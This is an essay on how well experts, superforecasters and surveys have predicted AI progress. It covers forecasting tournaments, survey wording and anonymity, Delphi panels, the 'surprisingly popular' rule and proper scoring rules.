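Founders of the field often made the opposite error and expected AI too soon. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) traced many of the best-known predictions to their original sources. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he gave 1978 as the date of an explosion in machine intelligence, and by 1970 he had moved it to around 1994. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

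Some other famous examples are weaker than they look. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs involving rough physical surroundings or face-to-face service. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it, and other researchers complained that the reporter had invented quotations.

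A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists gives a better picture of the consensus. About 27% expected computers with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected them to take longer. The median respondent therefore expected them by 2022, which was somewhat early but much later than Good's date. The field's reputation for absurd optimism comes mainly from a few of its most prominent members.

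Muehlhauser thinks that the failure of those forecasts made later researchers wary, and that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that the field had always been "on the border of respectability". Researchers could have become more cautious after the forecasts failed because they had learned from a mistake, because they feared looking like cranks, or both, and the historical record isn't enough to tell which.

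### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. Its 169 participants forecast threats to humanity and dozens of nearer events, discussed them in teams and tried to change one another's minds for prizes. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, later reported 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The difference hardly matters for the results, but often very few experts answered a given AI question.

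By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that came true.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
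| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each result is treated as a yes-or-no event, the superforecasters' average Brier score is about 0.82 and the experts' is about 0.58. A forecast of 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The four results reflect much the same trend, though, so they are closer to one bad miss than to four separate ones.

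Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, because the superforecasters did worse on AI but better on other subjects. The experts expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the real cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the result was 0.01 million. In all these cases the superforecasters predicted less technological change than the experts, which made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate.

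Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but the individual forecasters were less accurate than two very simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The forecasters' median was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, and it slightly outperformed the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

The discussions changed few minds. After four months, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% and the median expert at 6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk. Superforecasters expected that by 2060 there would be an "advanced AI" that could pass a demanding set of tests, and AI experts expected it by 2046.

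Hadshar reports that during the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35%. On a related question, the spread shrank by 42% among superforecasters and roughly tripled among experts. Only nine experts answered the first question and five the second, so a single person could account for most of the growth among experts. The superforecasters, a larger group, moved toward one another but not toward the experts.

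Participants blamed the format as much as stubbornness. In comments under the institute's announcement, one recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time the discussion had died down. Another thought written comment threads were poorly suited to such complicated disagreements. A third suspected that strong team identities encouraged "tribal stubbornness". One commenter put the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been the most committed to their views.

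In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were. The researchers suggest that people look for confirming evidence more freely when they face little risk of embarrassing feedback on their accuracy. On this account, the prospect of being proved wrong restrains short-range forecasts but not long-range ones.

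The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risk, so the results so far don't show which group to trust about the distant future.

### A community that expected fast progress

Forecasters who already expected fast progress did considerably better on AI. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, about a year ahead. Most had heard of the survey through the AI Digest, a newsletter about AI progress. Half of all respondents expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

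| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, real software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
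| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Most of the benchmark forecasts were close, but respondents clearly underestimated the Cybench score. Some had thought that companies would avoid publishing a high score because it would show that their models were dangerous. On FrontierMath, the AI Digest forecasts differed greatly from LEAP's. The median AI Digest reader expected 40% by the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right. Months later, in mid-2025, Todd was more bullish than most LEAP members but still expected only 32% by the end of 2026.

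Two things limit how far this counts in favour of believers in fast progress. They volunteered for the survey, so it can't show what people like them would forecast in general. Within the survey, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 did slightly worse than those who expected them later, although the difference was small enough to be chance. Being right about the next year's test scores is apparently little evidence that someone is right about 2040.

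Even this community underestimated the companies' revenue by almost half. Many respondents multiplied the current figure by two or three, in line with past growth, but revenue grew nearly fivefold. The following year, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the forecasts of AI's software engineering skill she had made on 14 January 2026 felt "much too conservative" within weeks.

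Forecasters can also overestimate how much they know. The computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) asked readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and for each one asked for a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On how well AI would do in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could contain the answer, whatever it turned out to be. If the readers had been well calibrated, about 90% of their ranges would contain the answer. Carlini saw the same overconfidence in people who thought AGI was about to take everyone's job and in people who thought language models would never be useful. This pattern could come from a community that rewards firm opinions on either side, or from ordinary overconfidence.

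### When a correct bold forecast is a bad sign

People who tell stories of vindicated forecasters start from a surprising event and look for those who predicted it. Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that an accurate forecast of an extreme event can be evidence of poor judgment. They support this with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and forecasts from the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists.

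In the AI test example, everyone expects a score of 50 before seeing private evidence. As before, the true score varies around 50 with a standard deviation of 20, and each forecaster's evidence varies around the true score by the same amount. A careful forecaster averages the evidence with the public expectation, while a reckless one reports the evidence unadjusted. A forecast above 80 counts as an extreme call, and it is correct if the true score also exceeds 80.

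| | Careful forecaster | Reckless forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Expected squared error | 200 | 400 |
| Chance of making an extreme call | 1.7% | 14.4% |
| Chance of making a correct extreme call | 1.1% | 4.4% |
| Share of extreme calls that are correct | 63% | 30% |

The reckless forecaster's error is twice as large, but she makes four times as many correct extreme calls because she makes so many more extreme calls overall. If the two types are equally common, someone who has just made a correct extreme call is 80% likely to be reckless. The bottom row distinguishes the two types, and filling it in requires the failed calls as well as the successful ones.

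FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011) reports that Denrell and Fang studied predictions from July 2002 to July 2005 by about 50 economists. They counted a forecast as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction. Economists who were better at calling extreme outcomes were worse forecasters overall, and the one with the most correct extreme calls had "by far, the worst forecasting record". Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, who correctly forecast high inflation when the consensus forecast was low, after a jeans manufacturer told him he couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two previous rounds, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

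Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show that scoring forecasts only on extreme outcomes is misleading. They simulated an ideal forecaster, who knew everything knowable in advance, and an "extremist", who added 2.5 to each of the same forecasts, on a scale where outcomes typically vary by about 1. Over all cases, the extremist's average miss was 2.51, against 0.64 for the ideal forecaster. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an average miss of 1.16 against 1.35. They propose grouping cases by forecast instead of by outcome, which means collecting all of someone's bold forecasts and checking how accurate they were.

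So one correct forecast by a mocked AI forecaster, such as Schmidt's on mathematics, is weak evidence of good judgment. Assessing that judgment would require the rest of the forecaster's record, and nobody has compiled that record for most of the people in the anecdotes. The same applies to sceptics who were right about a particular disappointment.

The parallel with economists is imperfect. Inflation goes up and down, so an economist who always expects a surge will be wrong in most years, whereas people who kept expecting fast AI progress have been right repeatedly because it has beaten the consensus for several years in a row. But those successes came from one underlying trend, so they count for less than the same number of independent successes. Denrell and Fang's result concerns a forecaster's own accuracy. A group that averages its members' forecasts can still gain from people who give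 their own evidence too much weight, as it did in the contest model, so a poor individual record isn't a reason to exclude them.

### Did ridicule make the forecasts slow?

Superforecasters and the public have little to fear from ridicule by AI researchers, yet both predicted slower progress than the field's experts in Todd's comparison, and superforecasters did so in the persuasion tournament too. If ridicule had held forecasts down, the experts should have predicted the slowest progress, because they are the most exposed to it. An earlier analysis for Open Philanthropy of a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes also found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks. So ridicule isn't needed to explain why forecasts were slow.

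Ridicule may still have affected researchers' forecasts. Researchers know more about AI than superforecasters do, and might have beaten them by more if nobody had mocked forecasts of fast progress. The AI Digest respondents come closest to an informed group whose community respected such forecasts, and they were more accurate. But they were self-selected, partly for believing in fast progress, so their accuracy could come from that belief, their community or their knowledge.

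Three simpler explanations cover most of the pattern.

One explanation is that forecasters trusted base rates, or how often similar things have happened before. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected forecasts from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, and those who gave low chances of AI solving a Millennium problem relied on how rarely anyone solves one. Only one of the seven had been solved since the prizes began in 2000. At that rate, the chance of another being solved between September 2025 and the end of 2027, with or without AI, is about 9%. Using base rates is a sound method for most questions. The no-change rule works in roughly the same way, and it beat most individuals in the persuasion tournament, although concern for reputation cannot affect it.

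Another is misreading a logarithmic trend, a mistake that Todd admits to. On a logarithmic scale, equal steps are equal multiples, so going from 2% to 4% on a test is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. If a score doubles every six months from 2%, it reaches 32% after two years. A forecaster who sees it rise by two points in the first six months and adds two more every six months expects 10%. (Scores can't double for ever, since they stop at 100%, so some caution is reasonable.)

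The third is doubt that a faster trend would last. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether it would stay fast, so Todd often forecast something halfway between the old and new rates. For example, if the length of task AI can do had been doubling every eight months and then began doubling every four, sixteen months later it would be 4 times as long on the old trend and 16 times as long on the new one. A forecast of three doublings, halfway between two and four, gives 8 times, which is half the true figure if the fast trend continues. The forecast was still defensible, because the trend might have reverted, and 8 times would then have been double the true figure.

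These explanations imply that forecasters will catch up once they see the mistake, and they have started to. Todd corrected the last two by the end of 2025 and was more accurate afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares LEAP members' answers in summer 2025 with those in April and May 2026, on a ten-level scale of how much AI will matter by 2040. Superforecasters raised their average by 0.39 of a level, experts by 0.20 and the public by 0.07. Superforecasters now expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the experts do, and they also expect AGI slightly earlier. LEAP's experts include many economists and policy researchers, so they are a different group from the AI researchers in the conference surveys. Still, superforecasters had been the slowest group and moved the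 most when the evidence changed, as people who follow evidence do.

The forecasts still lagged behind AI progress. All three groups expected the longest task AI could do reliably to reach three to four hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR measured Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Superforecasters may also face a social penalty, though. They are known for not being carried away, and other superforecasters read their reasoning, so they may fear looking gullible about a fashionable technology more than being somewhat too slow to recognise its progress. Their AI forecasts converged during the tournament, which is consistent with this fear but also with their learning from one another. Another Forecasting Research Institute project brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters,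 put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, while the other side put it at 20%.

The scoring wouldn't have stopped forecasters from understating their probabilities. A forecaster who believes 10% and says 2% worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.0064, and a very slight wish to seem level-headed would outweigh that. Superforecasters gave small probabilities to many of the things AI went on to achieve.

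The explanation that forecasters underestimated AI progress because they feared looking naive is hard to test. If every group whose forecasts were too slow is assumed to have feared something, no result could count against the theory that social penalties caused the error. One climate forecast does weigh against the explanation. People who discount every hopeful technology to avoid looking naive should also have been too pessimistic about climate, but superforecasters expected about thirty times as much carbon capture as there was. They seem to have made ordinary mistakes in both directions.

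Alexander suggests a milder social influence on the researchers' own surveys. He wonders whether people choose a time frame that sounds reasonable, showing support for the field without seeming to expect miracles. The 2016 respondents gave a median of 2061 when asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2138 when asked when machines could do the same for every occupation. If the wording alone moves the median by 77 years, many respondents can't have had a settled date in mind. They had no firm view to hide, so the pressure that makes dissenters falsify their views had little effect on them. But people without a settled view are also the easiest to influence, and a sense of which dates sound respectable could have determined their answers even if nobody mocked them.

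## Anonymous surveys and questions about colleagues' views

If researchers give dates because they sound respectable, the obvious remedy is to survey them anonymously. This removes the reputational motive, because nobody can mock or dismiss a forecaster they can't identify. But nobody can hold her to her answer either, so an anonymous survey may replace some cautious forecasts with careless ones.

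In anonymous surveys, the organisers usually know who gave each answer, but the public does not. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's anonymous survey of economic forecasters gives each person a code number, so researchers can follow someone's record for years without learning who it is. In a 1993 introduction to the survey, the economist Dean Croushore wrote that a forecaster who really expected 5% growth could say so without feeling pressure to match the consensus. In the same passage, which Marinovic and colleagues quote, he acknowledged that some economists expect anonymous forecasts to be less accurate because bad ones have few consequences. Forecasters in the survey are still somewhat accountable, since they typically stay on the panel only if their long-run accuracy is satisfactory.

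### Economists with and without their names

The best test of anonymity's effect would compare the same economists' answers in named and anonymous surveys. But people in the industry say that forecasters often send the anonymous survey the numbers they have already prepared for publication. Marinovic and colleagues suggest that forecasters do this because changing the numbers takes effort and brings no reward, and because they may worry that the organisers will notice a difference. Matching answers therefore wouldn't prove that the public forecasts were honest. An AI professor who has told journalists for years that human-level AI is fifty years away may well give the same answer in an anonymous survey because she has it ready.

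Marinovic and colleagues also found that forecasts were more spread out in the anonymous Philadelphia survey than in the Business Economic Outlook, which isn't anonymous. The theory of shading predicts this, but it is hard to reconcile with their own estimate that named forecasters gave their private evidence about twice the weight it deserved. In their model the spread is proportional to that weight, so honest anonymous forecasts should have been about half as spread out as the named ones. They suggest that forecasters may exaggerate even more when anonymous. That would be odd, because anonymous forecasters can't win publicity. Careless answers would also widen the spread, and the comparison isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

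Evidence on age is more informative. Lamont, in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, used the Business Week survey, which printed forecasters' names. He found that forecasters make more radical and significantly less accurate forecasts as they become older and more established. Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, repeated the test on the anonymous Philadelphia survey and got results that contradicted Lamont's. He argued that a difference in method between the surveys could explain both findings. The most obvious such difference is the printing of names. If that is the explanation, established economists exaggerate only when they can get credit for it, although the two panels may also have differed in other ways.

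Anonymity may therefore lead people who want to stand out to make more moderate forecasts, and help people who are afraid of standing out to make bolder ones. An anonymous survey about AI might get fewer forecasts at both the bold and timid extremes.

### When private meetings became public

The US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee went the other way, from private to published discussions. Staff taped its meetings to help write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. In autumn 1993, under pressure from Congress, Chairman Alan Greenspan disclosed that transcripts of past meetings existed, and the Federal Reserve began publishing them with a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare what members said before and after they knew outsiders would read their words.

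*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposals after the 1993 decision to publish transcripts of their meetings. The transcripts were to be released after five years, but that delay apparently wasn't enough to protect open disagreement.

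But publication also improved preparation. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used software that sorts speech by topic to compare newer members with experienced ones, who had less of a reputation left to build. After 1993, newer members brought more data and covered more topics when they discussed the state of the economy, but they took less part in the back-and-forth when the committee discussed what to do about interest rates. Newer members also gained influence, as measured by how much their remarks shaped what colleagues said later. This suggests that the better preparation outweighed the conformity.

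Neither study scored the members' forecasts, so the net effect on accuracy is unknown. But the benefit of publicity came from people preparing more, and organisers can encourage that without publishing names, for example by paying for careful work or sending each forecaster a private score.

### Delphi

The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, combines anonymity with discussion. A coordinator sends questions to experts who don't know who gave which answer, summarises the answers and some of the reasons, and sends the summary back so that everyone can revise. After a few rounds, the median usually becomes the group's forecast. In an early study, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a set amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and their last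 from 167 to 360. Nobody has been able to check whether they converged on the right number.

Delphi removes the fear of being laughed at, but people can still copy one another. As in the experiments on social influence, revising improves the group's answer only if people with worse first answers change them more. Delphi researchers call those who change their answers "swingers" and those who don't "holdouts". Anonymity ought to help, because well-informed holdouts face no social penalty for keeping their answers and swingers aren't embarrassed by changing theirs.

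In the studies covered by Gene Rowe and George Wright's 1999 review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, Delphi groups beat the average of separate individuals in twelve studies, lost in two and tied in two. Against ordinary discussion groups, they won five, lost one and tied two. Many of the studies had students answer factual questions, so the results are weaker evidence about experts predicting a new technology. But Woudenberg's *An evaluation of Delphi* (1991) found no clear advantage in accuracy and attributed the convergence of answers to group pressure. That pressure can persist even when answers are anonymous, because many coordinators ask only the people with outlying answers to explain themselves. Justifying an answer takes little effort, but in a cascade even a small penalty for disagreeing can be enough to make people who are nearly undecided conform.

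RAND also used the method to forecast AI, in a long-range study that Theodore Gordon and Helmer reported in 1964. The panel on automation gave a median date of about 1990 for a machine that could understand a standard IQ test and score above 150, which was at least thirty years too early. Anonymity does not prevent errors that most of a panel sincerely shares.

Delphi panels don't always converge. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, asked 272 experts which three of 24 AI risks most concerned them for the years to 2030. Only 26.8% of the experts chose the most common answer, weapons and cyberattacks. If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have appeared on about 12.5% of the lists.

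### The "surprisingly popular" answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking people for their own answer and what share of others they expect to give each answer, then choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. If 40% say yes but respondents expected only 25% to, the rule picks yes, even though most people said no.

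Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, presumably because it is large and famous, and they expected almost everyone to agree. The minority who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, and also realised that most people wouldn't know. Both groups therefore predicted many yes votes. Fewer people said yes than predicted, so the rule gave the correct answer, no.

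The same reasoning applies to a forecast. Suppose researchers all know that if AI is going to pass some milestone, 40% of them will have seen evidence that persuades them, and if it isn't, only 10% will have been misled into expecting it. Based on what everybody has read, they put the chance of the milestone at 43%. Someone who has seen favourable evidence raises that to 75%, and someone who hasn't lowers it to 33%. Each then predicts a share of yes votes between 10% and 40%, depending on how likely they think the milestone is.

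| | If the milestone is coming | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who say yes | 40% | 10% |
| Share predicted by those who say yes | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| Share predicted by those who say no | 20% | 20% |
| Average prediction | 25% | 21% |
| Rule picks | Yes | No |

The majority says no in both cases. In the first case, averaging the researchers' probabilities gives 50%, which favors neither answer. The rule gets both cases right because the actual share is always at one end of the range and the predictions fall inside it.

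Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It reduced errors by 48% on the capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where people had little idea how others would answer and mostly predicted a split near 50:50. When everyone predicts 50:50, the rule always picks the majority's answer.

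The art prices are the closest parallel to forecasts of AI. Respondents knew that expensive artworks are rare, so they tended to guess low. A typical art professional had about a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the professionals recognised this only about 10% of the time, because voting counted the same common knowledge once for every voter. The rule corrected for this by requiring only about 25% of the votes, instead of 50%, to call a work expensive. Forecasters who doubted that AI would solve a Millennium problem because people so rarely solve one were relying on common knowledge in much the same way.

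But to prove that the rule works, Prelec and colleagues assume a very large group whose members reason correctly, draw on independent evidence and know how opinion would divide in each possible situation. The rule still works under some departures from these assumptions, such as when people consider only the situation they think likelier. Even when the assumptions hold, it finds the answer that best fits the respondents' evidence, which may be wrong if that evidence is misleading. All 490 questions also had answers that somebody already knew. A forecast depends on events that haven't happened, so perhaps nobody has information as decisive as knowing that Harrisburg is Pennsylvania's capital.

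Social penalties can also distort the rule's results, because respondents' predictions of the vote depend on who has been speaking publicly. If researchers hide a view in public but reveal it in an anonymous survey, the view will be more popular than their colleagues predicted, and the rule will favour it whether or not it is true. The rule will also count against a view that a few people promote loudly, even if it is true, because colleagues will overestimate how many hold it.

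### Applying the rule to scaling

The 2022 Metasurvey collected respondents' own answers and their predictions of how others would answer, both of which the rule requires. Only 17% agreed that scaling up existing techniques would solve practically any important problem in the field, but respondents predicted that 47% would, so under the rule, the answer is no.

That adds almost nothing to the vote, since 83% had already said no. The predicted 47% may also reflect guesswork or how vocal enthusiasts are, and either way the gap would not be evidence about who is right.

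Later progress doesn't settle the question, but it has made "no" look like a much less safe answer. Companies trained far larger models, which soon did things that researchers had expected to take years. But the gains also came from reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and from tools such as the proof checker used for the Riemann hypothesis. Whether these count as "existing techniques" is debatable, because the training methods behind them mostly existed in some form in 2022. The statement also covers the rest of the century and requires solving practically every important problem, so nobody can score it yet.

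Researchers' doubts persisted. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites a later survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The two questions are different, but both results suggest that most researchers were sincerely sceptical about scaling and weren't just saying what they felt obliged to say.

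### Wording, and who answers

Anonymity protects survey respondents from their colleagues, but whoever writes the questions can still influence the answers. The best-known dispute about this influence concerns AI Impacts, the research group behind the 2016 and 2022 surveys that Alexander graded. In its 2023 survey, half of the respondents gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

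Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take the survey, but he declined after reading the questions. He objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them take an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answers to such questions could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

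Others criticized the sample. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences. She had ignored her invitation, as she usually ignores requests from strangers, and suspected that the survey attracted junior people and those keen to be heard.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers most of these points in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit in protest after starting. Half of the respondents also saw questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation, before the survey mentioned extinction. Three versions of the main extinction question gave medians of 5% or 10%. In response to the concern that people deeply worried about AI flooded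 the survey, Grace notes that only about 10% of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. People who had given the subject little or no thought gave the same median of 5%.

That last result answers Mitchell better than it answers Dietterich. If people who have hardly thought about the subject give the same number as everyone else, they may be taking a cue from the question. An experiment by Karger and colleagues, which AI Impacts discusses, makes this worry more serious. When one group first saw examples of very unlikely events, such as dying from a lightning strike, and then gave the chance of extinction as "1 in X", their answers were almost a million times lower. Grace replies that researchers have seen an effect that large only once. She adds that people who have thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines give similar or somewhat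 higher numbers, though we would expect lower ones if 5% were a mistake that more thought would correct. But those people may have thought a lot about the subject because they were worried.

In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed researchers who had posted AI papers online. To avoid suggesting an answer, they included an open question about the one thing that most worried respondents about AI. Of 3,718 answers, 3.4% named existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 8.8% for misinformation and 7.1% for jobs. The team presents this as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets, and argues that the AI Impacts framing makes that group's findings less valuable.

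The two results are compatible, though. A researcher might think AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and a 95% chance of spreading misinformation, and name misinformation as her main worry. A question about her main worry also leaves out her others. A further 4.0% of the answers concerned the control of AI systems or their alignment with human values, and Karanam, who did most of the sorting of answers into categories, admits in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story". Still, a 5% chance of human extinction is an enormous risk, and people who firmly believed in it would probably mention it more often. The answers to the open question suggest that many researchers will give 5% when asked but don't think about it much.

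Neither survey heard from most of the people it contacted.

| | AI Impacts, 2023 | UCL, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invited | about 20,000 | 99,516 |
| Began answering | 15% | 7.6% |
| Finished | 14% | 5.3% |
| Answers analysed | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| Payment | $50 | None |

Grace gives UCL's response rate as 4%, while UCL gives it as 7.6%. The lower figure matches the share of invited researchers whose answers UCL analysed, and the higher one counts everyone who began the survey. AI Impacts had a higher response rate on either measure, but the half of its respondents who answered 5% or more were only about 7% of the people it invited. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people who answer surveys like theirs probably don't represent the whole field.

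Who is surveyed can matter as much as how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares polls that used the same sentence, "Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority." In July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Field found that the AI experts least familiar with the basic ideas of AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe, so a survey's result depends partly on how many such experts it reaches.

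The date of the UCL survey also matters, because UCL ran it before reasoning models appeared (Tech Brew, 2025). *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Opinion may have shifted since 2024, but asking about policy can also reveal concerns that asking about someone's greatest worry misses.

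Dietterich also complains that most respondents don't analyse the risk carefully and that nobody asks them to justify their numbers. Croushore's critics feared the same carelessness, and the AI Impacts survey takes only about 15 minutes. Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates and says they are useful partly because they disprove the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried. Karanam similarly says that the value of the UCL answers isn't in their predictive power. Anonymity helps in finding out what researchers think, and for that purpose it matters less that nobody will ever score the answers.

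## Scored tournaments, markets, bets and AI forecasters

Anonymity lets a forecaster say what she thinks, but it gives her no reason to think hard. Scoring encourages both, because she can expect the best Brier score by working out what she believes and reporting exactly that.

Suppose a researcher thinks an AI milestone has a 60% chance of arriving next year, while her colleagues consider 20% the respectable answer. If she says 60%, she scores 0.16 if the milestone arrives and 0.36 if it doesn't, for an expected score of 0.24, where lower is better. If she says 20%, she scores 0.64 or 0.04, for an expected score of 0.40. Statisticians call a scoring rule like this one proper because nobody can expect to gain by misstating a belief.

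Whether she resists her colleagues depends on how much the difference of 0.16 matters to her. If a sponsor pays her $1,000 minus $1,000 times her score, giving in costs her $160 on average, so she will do it only if the ridicule would bother her more than losing that money. Lowering her forecast to 50% costs her only $10 on average, because the cost depends on the square of the gap between her forecast and what she believes.

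Delay weakens the incentive, because the ridicule would start this week and the money would come later. If the question concerns 2051 instead of next year, the $160 is twenty-five years away. At an interest rate of 5%, it is worth about $47 today, or $24 if she has only an even chance of being alive to collect it.

Rewarding only the top rank distorts forecasts in a different way, by encouraging exaggeration. Suppose ten forecasters all believe 60%, and one prize goes to the best score on a single question, with ties sharing it. If they all say 60%, each expects a tenth of the prize. Someone who says 100% instead worsens her expected score from 0.24 to 0.40 but has a 60% chance of winning the whole prize, because she wins whenever the event happens. Ottaviani and Sørensen found this kind of exaggeration in contests. It becomes riskier over a hundred questions, since hardly anyone is lucky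 that often, but it can still improve a forecaster's chance of winning when thousands of people compete for a few places.

### The Good Judgment Project

Experts don't always want their forecasts scored. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock had to promise 284 experts anonymity before they would make about 29,000 political predictions. He and Barbara Mellers later led the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers instead. It competed with four other research groups in a tournament that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began in 2011. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012, and could update them until the question closed.

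The project paid everyone who answered enough questions the same amount, $150 in the first year, however accurate they were. Accurate forecasters earned a place on a leaderboard, and the top 2% earned the title of superforecaster. Reputation therefore depended on the score, which removed the motive for forecasters to shade their forecasts toward the consensus. Rewarding rank could have encouraged exaggeration, but the volunteers were only mildly overconfident.

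*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the project randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone while seeing the spread of other people's forecasts, or to discuss the questions in online teams. The paper's version of the Brier score adds the squared errors for yes and for no, so always forecasting 50% on a yes-or-no question gives a score of 0.5.

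| Group | Forecasts in a question's first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained, first year | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone but seeing others' forecasts, untrained, first year | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| In teams, untrained, first year | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| In teams, trained, second year | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters in teams, second year | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

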